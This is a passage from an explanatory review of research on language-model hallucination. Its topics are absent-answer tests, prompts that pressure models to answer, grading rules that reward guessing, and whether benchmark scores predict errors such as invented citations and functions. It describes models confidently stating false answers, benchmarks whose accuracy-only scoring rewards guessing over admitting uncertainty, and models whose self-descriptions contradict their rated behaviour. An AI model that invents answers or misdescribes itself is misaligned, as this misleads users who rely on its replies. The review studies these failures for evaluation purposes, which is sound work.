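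The rate also depended on the type of picture. Jiang and colleagues report that, at the highest level, most models gave a time for nearly every unreadable clock, while several models almost never claimed that a missing object was present. Clocks and watches make up three of the eight categories, so a model that answered all of those and nothing else would have an overall rate of 37.5%, close to Qwen3-VL's.

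Part of the increase comes from the prompts' instructions rather than their tone. Under the fourth prompt for missing objects, models had to lean towards "present" when uncertain. Under the fifth, they had to reply "present" unless they were 100% certain that the object was absent. A model that is 95% sure there is no microphone follows this rule by replying "present", which is scored as a false answer. The fifth prompt for badges and clocks forbade refusal and so forced a choice, which means that both fifth prompts measure obedience as well as judgement.

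The paper gives two different average rates for InternVL2.5, 3.4% and 14.4%. A language model scored every reply from 1 to 5, with 3 or more meaning a false answer. InternVL2.5's average score never rose above 1.24, so at most 12% of its replies could have scored 3 or more, yet the other scoring method found over 14% false answers at every level. The researchers ran this model twice, so the numbers may come from different runs. The results also include 83 pictures, out of 800, that an automatic check flagged as possibly not meeting their design, for instance because part of a time was readable.

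### Rewording the question

A gentler change is to ask the same thing in other words. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, took trivia questions that a model had got wrong and asked them again in up to 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and sampling settings. They sorted the errors into three groups:

- *semantic illusions*, where at least one version of the question produced the right answer
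- *confabulations*, where every version produced a wrong answer without any sign of doubt
- *expressed uncertainty*, where no version produced the right answer but the model admitted doubt at least once

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on ordinary questions with known answers. With ten paraphrases, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When the researchers told the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions barely changed.

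Permission to decline therefore had a large effect on the errors that no rewording could fix. But the 32% includes any question where the model answered "I don't know" to at least one version, even if it answered every other version wrongly, so it is not the rate at which the models declined.

An error can fall into the first group just as easily, because one correct answer among the 30 paraphrases is enough. For a typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered 17% of the paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%. Luck could explain some of these correct answers. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing the answer each time, and the guesses are independent, it will be right at least once in 79% of sets of 30 tries. Finding a rewording that fixes the error therefore doesn't show that the model had already learned the answer.

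The groups predicted which errors other methods could fix. Seven methods that check for signs of uncertainty were given only the original question. They corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 4% of the confabulations. This supports the distinction, although errors on questions a model sometimes gets right should be easier to fix anyway.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychologists asking people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many reply "two", though they know that the ark was Noah's. This is an absent-answer item, and Kim and colleagues' definitions would fit such items only if testers counted declining to answer as correct, because no rewording can produce a right answer that doesn't exist. Testers could then separate false answers that disappear under some wordings from those that persist under all of them. About ten paraphrases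 should be enough, since labels based on ten agreed well with labels based on all 30. Nobody has yet sorted false answers in this way, but one model called a clock hard to read at one prompt and said it was set at 10:10 at the next, and that false answer would belong with those that disappear under some wordings.

### When guessing pays

Models may also answer too readily because their developers grade them on accuracy alone. Kalai and colleagues argued this in their 2025 preprint and published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). A short calculation shows when guessing starts to raise a model's expected score.

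Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs *k* points and declining earns nothing. A respondent that has a probability *p* of being right can expect this score from answering:

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

Answering is better than declining when this is above zero, which means that *p*(1 + *k*) must be greater than *k*. The break-even rule is therefore to answer only if

*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

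| Cost of a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 0% |
| 1 point | 50% |
| 3 points | 75% |
| 9 points | 90% |

Under accuracy-only grading, shown in the first row, an answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A tester who wants to avoid negative marks can get the same thresholds by giving *k*/(1 + *k*) of a point for declining and nothing for a wrong answer.

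On a test that includes absent-answer items, *p* = (1 − *a*) × *q*, where *a* is the respondent's estimate of the probability that the right answer is missing, and *q* is its estimate of the probability that it would pick the right answer if it were there. Suppose a model estimates *a* at 30% and *q* at 80%. Then *p* = 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, so the model should answer if a mistake loses 1 point and decline if a mistake loses 3.

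Many absent-answer tests also give a point for correctly declining. Declining is then worth *a* points on average, and the rule becomes

*p* > (*k* + *a*)/(1 + *k*)

In the same example, a 1-point penalty now puts the threshold at 0.65, so the model should decline. Even with no penalty, the model should decline if it thinks the answer is more likely to be missing than its best pick is to be right. Adding absent-answer items to an ordinary benchmark and crediting the model for declining them would therefore reduce the reward for guessing, even without negative marks.

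Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that appear on prominent leaderboards and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' messages. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 points out of 10, and an otherwise fair reply with made-up facts could score 5 or 6.

This shows what the benchmarks reward, but not that the reward caused the behaviour. Testing the cause would require training similar models under different grading rules and comparing them. Developers also do not always choose the model with the highest accuracy. OpenAI, where three of the article's four authors work or used to work, released GPT-5-mini although it is less accurate than the older o4-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

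Grading can't be the only cause either, because base models give false answers before anyone tunes them for a benchmark. The article gives a separate, mathematical argument for these models, about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The share of such facts that occur exactly once in the training text indicates how many others never occur in it, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. A base model whose probabilities match its training text can't tell the right date for a missing birthday from the 364 wrong ones, but it has learned that questions about birthdays are usually answered with a date. Kalai and colleagues prove that its error rate will be at least roughly the share of facts that occur once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text occur once, the model should get about 20% or more wrong. The proof assumes that every question has a right answer, so it gives no figure for absent-answer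 items, though there is no obvious reason why a model that produces dates for unknown birthdays wouldn't also produce them for people who never existed.

### Telling the model how it will be graded

Testers usually apply penalties after the model has replied, so the model can't take them into account. Kalai and colleagues propose an *open rubric*, which states the grading rule next to the question. A model could then guess when there is no penalty for a wrong answer and decline to answer when the penalty is large.

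One comparison shows how much stating a scoring rule can matter. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini answered SimpleQA first with no rule, then with a note telling them to guess if unsure because only fully correct answers would earn credit. The figures are percentages of all replies.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
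| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

With no rule stated, o4-mini is more accurate, but a penalty of just 0.09 points per mistake would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower score in the first test came from declining to answer more often, not from being less able to answer correctly.

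GPT-5-mini was also fairly good at choosing which questions to decline. When told to guess, it answered about an additional 62% of all the questions, but the share it got right rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on about 9% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer.

The article's main experiment used four larger models. The table gives their average scores per question when 1 point was deducted for each mistake, with and without the penalty stated in the prompt.

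| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models did better when they could see the penalty, and they generally declined more as it rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model scored below zero, the score it would have got by declining every question. A negative score at a 9-point penalty means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were right.

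The researchers also tried to reduce made-up answers by having a model answer each question twice, compare the two answers, and decline if they were inconsistent. With no scoring rule stated, this lowered the accuracy of all four models, including Grok 4's from 49% to 36%. The article reports that with an open rubric the method helped at every penalty, including zero. But at zero the researchers changed the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined, so that result doesn't show that an open rubric makes caution useful when wrong answers aren't penalized. With a 1-point penalty, the original method raised scores whether or not the models were told about the penalty (GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.28 when it was not told). Caution improves scores because of the penalty, and stating the penalty gives the model a chance to be cautious without outside help.

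SimpleQA contains only ordinary questions. Kim and Jung's test comes closest to using an open rubric on absent-answer items. Despite a warning about penalties, GPT-5 picked a wrong option in about a tenth of its replies. A model that has worked out the solution and found that it is not listed should give every option almost no chance of being right, so even a tiny penalty should make it decline. Those errors are therefore hard to explain as sensible gambles. Kalai and colleagues concede that people seldom tell a model how serious a mistake would be, so good results with an open rubric may not carry over to everyday use.

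### Training models to reason

Reasoning models work at length before replying, which gives them more chances to detect that an answer is missing but also to construct a case for a false one. In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science.

That average does not describe every reasoning model. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of SimpleQA questions, while o4-mini, a reasoning model from the same company, declined 3%. Other parts of their training must matter a lot, and GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining when instructed in one sentence to guess. This comparison uses ordinary questions, and the two models differ in many ways besides how often they decline. A clean test would give matched absent-answer and present-answer items to two versions of one model that differ only in their reasoning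 training.

### What "confident" means

Researchers use "confident" for at least three things. Suppose a model wrongly picks tin as the metal that is liquid at room temperature. Its *tone* is confident if it writes "It is tin" rather than "It might be tin". Its *stated probability* is the figure it gives when asked how sure it is. Its *token probability* is the probability it assigned to the word "tin" while writing. A model can be very confident in one sense and not at all in another, because it can assign a very high probability to the words "I'm not sure".

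An open rubric gives another measure of confidence, since a model that answers when a mistake loses it 9 points is acting as if it were more than 90% sure. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) measured tone by whether models hedged without being asked to. The table sorts the studies by what they measured and whether their questions had answers.

| Study | Measure of confidence | Questions |
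|---|---|---|
| Sadi and colleagues | Tone | Ordinary, and the same questions with the subject removed |
| Kim and colleagues | Tone, compared with internal signals | Ordinary |
| Jiang and colleagues | Tone, and a stated figure for missing objects | Absent-answer |
| Kalai and colleagues | Willingness to answer at a stated penalty | Ordinary |
| Cacioli | Token probability | Ordinary |
| Góral and colleagues | Token probability | Absent-answer |
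| *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* | Probability returned for each choice | Absent-answer, among others |

### Tone

Sadi and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any replies, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. They asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in full and with its subject removed. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The shortened question doesn't identify the chief, so it is close to an absent-answer item. But the researchers scored replies against the original answer, so a model that guessed Geronimo's tribe counted as right.

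The five models asked for the missing information, or refused to answer, on 34% of the shortened questions (32% to 36% for each model) and answered the rest. Of those answers, 52% were wrong, compared with 39% of the answers to the complete questions. The models stated what they had assumed or mentioned that something was missing in only 27 of the 471 answers to shortened questions.

Across shortened and complete questions, 75% of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The models hedged more often when they were wrong (25%) than when they were right (11%), but this was little help to a reader. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one sounds less sure 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. The models hedged 27% of their wrong answers to shortened questions and 22% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference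 small enough to be chance.

"Wrong with confidence" slightly overstates these results. Only 2% of the wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". The large middle group included both plain statements and answers containing words such as "likely", which many readers would call a hedge. The prompt also asked for concise answers, which may have reduced how often the models expressed doubt. The two raters at first agreed only moderately about tone. After re-reading the definitions and scoring again, they agreed on every reply. This shows that they had settled on a common rule, but readers might not apply the same one.

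The study also contains a small, unplanned test of absent answers. Fourteen of the complete questions came from multiple-choice exams and referred to a list of options ("Which of the following") that the researchers had not included. Putting these questions to five models made 70 prompts. The models declined only 12 complete questions in total, so they answered at least 58 of the 70 (83%). Some of the questions may make sense without their options, which would lower the true error rate.

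The 1-to-5 score on the Ghost-100 pictures is meant to capture how confidently and specifically a model makes things up. Jiang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-VL's average score rose from 2.80 with the mildest prompt to about 3.29 with the most insistent. But the average includes replies that gave no false answer, so it rises whenever false answers become more common. If the replies without a false answer averaged 2, the false answers averaged about 4.1 with the mildest prompt and 4.0 with the most insistent. The model may have made things up more often without sounding more confident.

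### Stated and token probabilities

The prompts about missing objects required the models to state their confidence, but the few published replies suggest that this figure is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Asked about a microphone that was not there, one model replied "absent", switched to "present" at the third and fourth prompts, and returned to "absent" at the fifth, giving a confidence of 95 each time. In another example, the figure stayed at 95 when a model changed its answer about whether a picture contained chalk. Jiang and colleagues chose these replies as illustrations, so the examples do not show how common the pattern is.

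A model can state accurate probabilities and still give false answers. A common check of stated confidence is whether answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could pass this check perfectly by stating 0% confidence and getting every question wrong, while one that stated 0% but was always right would fail completely. On matched pairs, it is more useful to check whether stated confidence drops when the tester removes the right answer, as it did for the students who answered questions about a filmed robbery.

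Token probability is harder to obtain. Sadi and colleagues requested it, but the service that ran their models returned empty fields. Cacioli found that token probability depends on an answer's wording as well as its truth, so it is also an imperfect guide.

A model's internal states may be a better guide to its wrong answers than the doubt it expresses. Kim and colleagues compared methods for detecting wrong answers and found that those relying on doubt expressed in the reply were the worst at catching confabulations, which contain no such doubt. Among methods based on uncertainty, those that read the model's internal states caught confabulations best. Giving the models permission to say "I don't know" removed many of their wrong answers, but the uncertainty-based methods then missed half of the few confabulations that remained, compared with about a third without that permission.

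## Whether test scores predict errors on real tasks

A low false answer rate on questions about metals or invented plants matters mostly if it means fewer made-up answers in practical work. Psychologists checked for a similar link in eyewitnesses by giving the same people pairs of unfamiliar faces and lineups without the culprit. A limited search found no study that gives language models eyewitness-style pairs, forced and non-forced, and relates the scores to errors on a practical task. The available evidence is indirect. Some studies link one test to another, and others measure errors on realistic tasks but include no absent-answer test for comparison.

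### The missing study

Researchers would need to give each model matched questions with and without the correct answer among the options, once as forced choice and once as non-forced choice. They could calculate discriminability (d′) and response bias (c) from the non-forced answers, and use the forced answers to check whether the model's confidence in its picks drops when the correct option is missing.

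The same models would then do a practical task where someone can check their errors. For instance, each model could act as a legal assistant and receive 300 requests for a court decision on a point of law. No such decision would exist for half of the requests. The models should have the prompt and search tools that a law firm would give them, since both can change the result.

The researchers should also write down their prediction and scoring rules before seeing the task results. With two formats, several scores and several kinds of error, they could calculate dozens of correlations, and a few would look strong by chance.

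### Models as test subjects

A study of this question treats each model as one subject, with a test score and an error rate on the real task. The correlation between test scores and error rates measures how well the test predicts errors. If both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.4 means that in a random pair of models, the one with the worse test score makes more errors on the task about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

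A study of 20 models can barely detect a correlation of that size. The usual way to find its 95% interval is to convert *r* to a scale on which chance errors are roughly even, add and subtract the margin of error, and convert back:

z = artanh(0.4) = 0.424

margin = 1.96/√(20 − 3) = 0.475

The interval runs from −0.05 to 0.90 on the converted scale, which corresponds to correlations from about −0.05 to 0.72. The data would be compatible with either no link or a strong one. A study would need about 47 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4.

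Unreliable scores make a correlation between the test and real tasks harder to detect. If the test has a reliability of 0.6 and the task measure 0.7, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.32, and detecting that takes about 73 models. Testers can improve reliability by giving each model hundreds more items, but finding more models is harder. Models from the same developer also share training data and methods, so 20 models from five developers provide less information than 20 unrelated ones.

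General ability is another difficulty. More capable models tend to do better at almost everything, so two tests can correlate without sharing anything more specific. If *x* is the test score, *y* the error rate on the task and *g* a measure of general ability, the correlation that remains after allowing for ability is

(*r*xy − *r*xg × *r*yg) / √((1 − *r*xg²)(1 − *r*yg²))

If false answer rates on the absent-answer test correlate at 0.5 with errors on a real task, and both correlate at −0.7 with general ability, then the correlation after controlling for ability is (0.50 − 0.49)/0.51, or about 0.02. In that case, the test would add almost nothing to predictions of those errors based on an ordinary benchmark.

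This correction can also remove too much. A capable model may make fewer things up because it is better at detecting that an answer is missing, and the formula counts that advantage as general ability. The corrected figure therefore measures only whether adding the test predicts errors better than a general benchmark alone. For someone choosing a model, that is usually more useful than knowing whether the test predicts errors on its own, since general benchmark scores are freely available.

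### Skill carries over, readiness mostly does not

Dong and colleagues come closest to testing prediction. They asked 44 open models whether using a tool, such as a humidifier in a dry room, would help, and scored each model on its skill at telling when to act and its readiness to act. To estimate the reliability of these scores, they split the questions into random halves, keeping questions about the same situation together. Both scores were very reliable, at 0.91 for skill and 0.97 for readiness.

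They then compared 18 of the models on four outside tests of when to act. One, QuestBench, is close to an absent-answer test. Half of its 1,878 tasks lack a piece of information needed for a single correct answer, and the model has to classify each task as answerable or not. The table gives the correlation between each score and its counterpart on the outside test.

| Outside test | What the model must decide | Skill | Readiness |
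|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | Whether a listed function fits the request | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| QuestBench | Whether the task contains enough information | 0.69 | −0.02 |
| When2Call | Whether to call a tool or reply in some other way | 0.67 | −0.01 |
| When2Tool | Whether the task needs a tool | 0.02 | 0.19 |

Skill carried over to three of the four tests, and general ability explains only part of this. The three correlations fell to between 0.62 and 0.64 when the researchers controlled for model size, and to between 0.52 and 0.55 when they controlled for scores on MMLU, an academic test. Only 15 of the models had MMLU scores, and the correlations adjusted for them were borderline statistically significant.

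Models' readiness to act on the test mostly did not carry over to the real tasks. The one sizeable correlation, on BFCL, depends on three models and falls to 0.21 without them. The eyewitness experiments found the opposite pattern, with people's readiness to choose predicting their lineup errors better than their recognition skill predicted correct identifications. Both tasks in those experiments used faces and let people pick or reject, which may have helped readiness carry over. But QuestBench and When2Tool use yes-or-no answers, as the humidifier questions do, so a change of format can't fully explain the models' results.

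These low correlations are weak evidence that no link exists. With 18 models, the 95% interval around −0.02 runs from about −0.48 to 0.45, which includes the correlation from the eyewitness experiments. The result also depends on which models are included. Dong and colleagues excluded models with skill scores below a cutoff because those models' readiness is hard to estimate. Lowering the cutoff slightly adds two models and changes the correlation for When2Call from −0.01 to −0.46.

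A further experiment shows that readiness is not entirely specific to one test. Dong and colleagues found that pushing models' internal activity in a certain direction made them answer "yes" more often, and trained four models to imitate copies of themselves that had been pushed this way. The trained models became readier to act on six other tests, in all 23 combinations of model and test that the researchers scored, while their skill stayed about the same. Part of the change was only a stronger tendency to produce the word "yes". But on the two tests without yes-or-no answers, both models that the researchers checked shifted further than copies trained only to say "yes" more often.

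The same training can therefore change a model's readiness on many tests, even though differences between models on one test don't reliably predict differences on another. A model's readiness on a given test probably depends on both a general tendency and how it responds to that test's wording and subject. Laubrock concludes that the threshold is a property of the model and the prompt together. Wording also changed the effect of telling models how common AI-written texts were. In the instruction-trained Gemma 3 4B, a second wording moved the log odds of answering "AI" only about half as far as the first.

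### Errors in realistic conversations

Studying whether test scores predict errors on real tasks also requires a good measure of those errors. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) offer one of the more realistic measures in *HALLUHARD*. They wrote or collected 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three replies. They prompted the tested models to support their factual claims with citations.

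For the first three subjects, a program selected up to five claims from each reply, searched the web and read the cited sources in full where it could. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the source did not exist as cited or did not fully support the claim. For programming, it judged each reply as a whole and counted as a hallucination any reply that contained an invented package, import or function. The table gives the hallucination rates, in percent, for some of the 17 configurations.

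| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 46.9 | 87.3 | 83.8 | 41.2 | 64.8 |
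| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 | 76.8 |
| GLM 4.7, reasoning | 67.7 | 90.7 | 90.9 | 59.2 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 | 85.1 |

These rates are high partly because the scoring is strict. A true claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source supports only part of it, or if the citation gives the wrong year. On research questions without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 cited a source incorrectly in 39% of claims, and the source did not support the claim in 84%. Only the 39% figure includes invented sources, the closest thing in HalluHard to a false answer about something that does not exist.

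HalluHard also does not measure whether models decline too often. Fan and colleagues argue that sampling a fixed number of claims from each reply keeps the comparison fair to models that write more. But admissions of uncertainty don't count as errors, so a model that made one safe claim per reply and declined to say anything else would get a perfect score.

HalluHard seems fairly steady as a measure of differences between models, though. Running GLM 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.5 at other temperatures changed their averages by less than half a point. In a sample of just over 120 claims, the automatic judge agreed with two human annotators on 97% of decisions about whether a source existed as cited and 88% of decisions about whether it supported the claim.

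### Whether an absent-answer test matches HalluHard

No published absent-answer test shares enough models with HalluHard to compare rankings. Roig tested only one HalluHard model, GLM 4.7, on facts missing from documents. Kim and Jung found more false answers from GPT-5-mini than from GPT-5, and HalluHard ranks them in the same order. But rankings of two models would match by chance half the time, and the two models' false answer rates came from different sets of questions.

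Results on short factual questions that do have answers suggest caution in using test scores to predict errors on real tasks. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Pro scored far above GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 when the scoring deducted a point for each mistake. On HalluHard, the three models' averages are within five points of each other, with GPT-5 set to reason.

Across the 15 HalluHard configurations without web search, the published error rates for any two of the four subjects correlate at between 0.66 (medical and programming) and 0.95 (research and medical). A model's error rate on one practical task can therefore predict its error rate on another fairly well. The rates fall steadily from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini to GPT-5, which suggests that much of the correlation comes from general ability, not necessarily from a specific tendency to make things up. The correlations may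 also be higher because the subjects other than programming share a judge and a scoring method, and because several configurations are the same model with reasoning switched on or off.

Web search changes the models' ranking. It halved Claude Opus 4.5's average error rate, bringing it below GPT-5.2's. In programming, however, search slightly raised Claude's error rate and halved GPT-5.2's. A test given to models without their tools could therefore predict fairly well how often each one errs when answering from memory, but fail to predict which product will make fewer errors with search.

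Conversations add another source of error that a test of separate questions can't capture. In the three subjects other than programming, hallucinations became more common in later replies, partly because models repeat their own mistakes. On research questions, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply appeared again later. In programming, the rate fell as the conversation went on, probably because users' requests became narrower.

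Fan and colleagues included a small absent-answer test. They asked for details of invented artworks and research papers, and of real but obscure ones, with 50 questions in each group. Models declined more often when the thing was invented and made more errors when it was real. A model can therefore have a low false answer rate on invented things and still make many errors about obscure real ones.

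This does not contradict Jung and Gonen, who found that models which decline more often on invented names also tend to decline more often on rare real ones. An absent-answer test could rank models correctly for obscure subjects and still understate how often all of them will be wrong. Fan and colleagues did not report whether the models that answered the most questions about invented things also had the highest rates in the long conversations. Checking this would be an easy first step towards the missing study, though the number of models would be small.

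### Recognising an answer and producing it

Practical tasks are usually open-ended, so a choice test can predict errors on them only if the two formats measure much the same thing. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, found a large gap between the two formats. They asked three models who wrote each of 9,108 real academic papers, giving only the title and year. They scored each reply by dividing the number of wrong and missing names by the number of different names in the reply and the real author list combined. If a paper has three authors and the model gives three names, one of them right, there are five different names, of which two are wrong and two are missing, so the error rate is 4/5, or 80%.

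For papers with two or fewer citations, the error rate was above 98% for all three models. For the most cited papers, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

GPT-4o then took a multiple-choice version with four lists of authors per paper, one of which was correct. On the papers with the fewest citations, it picked the right list about 84% of the time, or 79% after a correction for guessing, even though it could name almost none of these authors unaided. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the errors on the open-ended version come mostly from a failure to retrieve what the model has learned.

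GPT-4o may instead have associated some of the names with the paper's topic without remembering the paper. In one harder version of the test, each wrong list differed from the right one by a single author, and the score hardly changed. In another, the wrong lists included people who had worked with the paper's first author, and the score dropped but stayed well above chance. These results suggest that association with a topic or research group explains some of the success, but not all of it.

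The gap means a high score on an ordinary multiple-choice test gives little assurance that a model will answer open questions correctly. The study provides less evidence about tests that omit the correct answer, because its options always included the right list and its open prompt required names without offering a way to decline. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt may overstate how often a model would volunteer invented authors. Only GPT-4o took the multiple-choice version, so it is also unknown whether models would rank differently on the two formats. A useful extension would remove the right list from half of the items, add a "none of these" option, and test many models on both formats.

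In the study, each doubling of a paper's citations reduced the odds of an error by about 35%, after allowing for the number of authors, the field and other features of the paper. Five doublings, from 4 citations to 128, would cut the odds to about 12% of their starting value. The obscurity of a subject may therefore predict a particular mistake better than the model's score on a general test.

A poor choice of items can also hide real differences between models. A test of only papers with few citations would have given all three models nearly the same score, even though Claude Sonnet 4.5 made less than half as many errors as GPT-4o on famous papers.

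### Consistent scores that predict nothing

Psychologists don't trust a test just because its results are consistent, and two recent studies of language models show why. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits that vary between language models, such as refusing ambiguous requests or adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five scales, all with very high internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93).

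Contreras then collected 2,500 ordinary replies from the same models, and 151 people rated a sample for the same five habits. The average correlation between a model's description of itself and its rated behaviour was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but the raters found it slightly more guarded than average.

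Unreliable ratings do not explain this result. The reliability of the human ratings ranged from 0.31 to 0.62, so the highest correlation possible was between about 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the scale. The raters agreed most on how guarded a model was, and the correlation on that scale was −0.14. Wordiness was the only scale that showed some agreement, with a correlation of 0.40.

This objection to absent-answer tests is weaker than it may seem, because such tests record what a model does when the answer is missing, while Contreras's questionnaire records how a model describes itself. But another of the study's findings applies to both. Contreras also wrote items in which the model chose among four ways to handle a described situation. The models' rankings on these items were unrelated to their rankings on the self-description items for the same habits, with an average correlation of −0.07.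 If changing a questionnaire's format can change the rankings this much, testers can't assume that a multiple-choice test and an open task measure the same tendency.

The study also casts doubt on automatic scoring. Models whose replies contained more phrases typical of refusals received lower human ratings for guardedness (a correlation of −0.42), so counting such phrases would have tended to rank the models in the wrong order. On the scale for responsiveness, models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. Language models used as judges may share tendencies with the models they judge, so a study that used a language model to grade both the absent-answer test and the practical task could find a correlation that comes partly from the grader.

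Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, explain how a test can be consistent without measuring what its name suggests. They gave 56 models a personality questionnaire in which some items point towards a trait and others away from it. A person who agrees with "I worry about things" should disagree with "I keep my cool". If *F* is a respondent's average answer to the first kind of item, *R* the average answer to the second and *m* the midpoint of the scale, then

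trait = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2

bias = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*

On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that averages 4 on both kinds of item has a neutral trait score of 3 and a bias of +1. Its answers show only that it tends to pick high numbers, but it would have scored as anxious on a questionnaire containing only the first kind of item.

This bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models on the five personality traits, compared with 9% to 16% among nearly 21,000 people. Five models each answered every item with the same number.

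A test's apparent reliability depended almost entirely on its design. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, the models' answers became less consistent as the share of reversed items rose (*r* = −0.95). Where nearly all the items pointed the same way, Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced tests, the consistency disappeared. This applied equally to tasks in which models chose between gambles, so replacing questions about behaviour with a sample of behaviour does not solve the problem by itself.

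On a test made up only of absent-answer items, a model that declined every question would look both reliable and careful. A questionnaire without reversed items has the same defect.

Meyer and colleagues' results are compatible with models having a real readiness to answer. They treat response bias as a nuisance because they want to measure personality, whereas an absent-answer test is partly meant to measure one such bias, the readiness to give an answer. The test must separate this readiness from a preference for a particular letter, position or word. Meyer and colleagues also found that each model's biases were stable within one type of test but less so between questionnaires and tasks. Similarly, Dong and colleagues' readiness scores were almost perfectly reliable on one set of questions but poor at predicting readiness on others.

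### One general test or a test for each task

A tester can run a short general test on a new model within hours, before anyone has decided what to use the model for, and can generate fresh items if the old ones leak into training data. Realistic tasks take much longer to score. Fan and colleagues' two annotators took about ten hours to check the roughly 120 claims in ten replies. A general test with matched items can also show whether a model can't detect missing answers or is too ready to answer, which an error count on a practical task often can't show.

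The argument for testing each task directly is that a moderately correlated general test improves predictions only a little. Suppose a software company wants to know how often a new model will invent functions. In HalluHard, the hallucination rates on programming tasks for the 15 configurations without web search had a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, so someone who predicted the average for every model would typically be wrong by about that much. If a general test correlated with the programming rate at 0.4, using it would reduce the typical error to 16 × √(1 − 0.4²), or between 14 and 15 points.

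Checking 50 of the model's own programming replies would give a much better estimate of how often it invents things. If about half contained an invention, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points. A general test would need a correlation of about 0.9 with the task to be as accurate. Even predicting from the legal rates in HalluHard, which correlate with the programming rates at 0.79, would leave a typical error of about 10 points.

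Dong and colleagues pushed five models towards acting more readily on five outside tests. Accuracy fell in 12 of the 25 combinations of model and test, because some of the models were already too ready to act on those tests. When they instead used 50 labelled examples from each test to decide which way to push and how hard, accuracy fell in only one combination. Knowing how a model behaved on the target task was more useful than assuming that all models were too cautious, as most had been on the humidifier questions.

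Direct testing works less well when errors are rare. If a model makes something up in 1% of its replies, there is a 60% chance that a sample of 50 contains no such reply. Comparing the safety of two careful models could then take thousands of checked replies. A general test that includes questions that have no answer but tempt a model to give one produces far more errors, and could distinguish the two models with a few hundred questions. But the result would be useful only if errors on these questions predict the rare errors on ordinary ones, which no study has yet shown.

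Until such a study exists, it is safer to build absent-answer items from the task itself. A law firm could take real requests from its files, replace some with matched requests for decisions that do not exist, and run both kinds through the system it plans to use. This keeps the subject, prompt, search tools and conversation length close to those of real work. A general test can help narrow a long list of models if it improves on a ranking by general ability alone. Dong and colleagues' results suggest that a score for skill at detecting missing answers is more likely to improve on that ranking than a score for readiness to answer.
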